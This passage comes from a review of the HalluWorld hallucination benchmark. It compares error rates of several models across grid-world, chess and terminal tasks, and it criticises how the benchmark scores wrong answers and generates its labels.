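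Models also relied too much on written notices. In one level, the notice board showed where objects had been at the start, and models tended to repeat those positions after a river had moved them. Even a correct notice could increase errors. With thinking off, Opus got 42.0% of the questions in one causal level wrong when a notice explained the rules, compared with 28.4% without one.

### How far the results carry over

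The rates differ widely even between parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 got a quarter of the causal questions wrong in the grid worlds, but only about 1% in chess and in the terminal. Its error rate on uncertainty questions was 0.1% in the grid worlds and 23.1% in the terminal. The terminal logs are much closer to real work, so a developer who relied on the grid result would have been too confident that the model would acknowledge uncertainty.

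The results also depend on how the researchers present the same world. GPT-4o's rate in the grid worlds was 6.8% when it received a list of objects in words and 13.6% when it received a map drawn in typed characters. GPT-5.5's overall rate in the main grid test was 5.0%. In a separate experiment, it got 27.4% of questions wrong when they came during a running record of moves through the grid worlds, and 40.7% wrong when it saw the same states without that record.

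Thinking cut GPT-5.5's overall error rate in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%, but raised Opus's causal error rate in the grid worlds from 20.1% to 25.2%. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer, while those with thinking on had about 16,000 more. Some of the apparent difference between models therefore comes from how many tokens the test allowed them. *HalluWorld* makes this point about the terminal results.

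A deeper problem is that the terminal part of the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, which Liu and colleagues had said they wanted to avoid. In that part, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 94.1% and its hallucination rate of 5.9% add up to 100%. Most people would call a miscounted chess capture a counting mistake rather than a hallucination, even though it is a false claim.

The uncertainty questions can penalize claims that the formula doesn't classify as hallucinations. Suppose a model guesses that a sealed room contains a red ball, and it does. The claim is true in the simulated world, so it isn't a hallucination under the formula. But the expected answer is "can't determine", so the benchmark marks the guess wrong. This scoring seems right, and it means that unsupported claims count as hallucinations even when they are true.

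Some of the labels also don't follow automatically from a simulation. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and answers from the logs and file records, then rated its own questions for difficulty and for whether they had a clear answer. One question asks what would have happened if the agent had renamed a setting in its code, and the expected answer is that the program would have run. That is probably right, but the log doesn't show it because the agent fixed the code differently.

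These failures are likely to occur outside the benchmark too. An agent that trusts an outdated notice over what it can see could also trust an old comment in a program over the code itself, and *MIRAGE-Bench* found agents ignoring what was on the screen in more realistic settings. But *HalluWorld* mostly gives models the evidence they need and tests whether they use it. It hardly tests recall of obscure facts, so a model could do well on all three parts and still invent a birthday or a citation.
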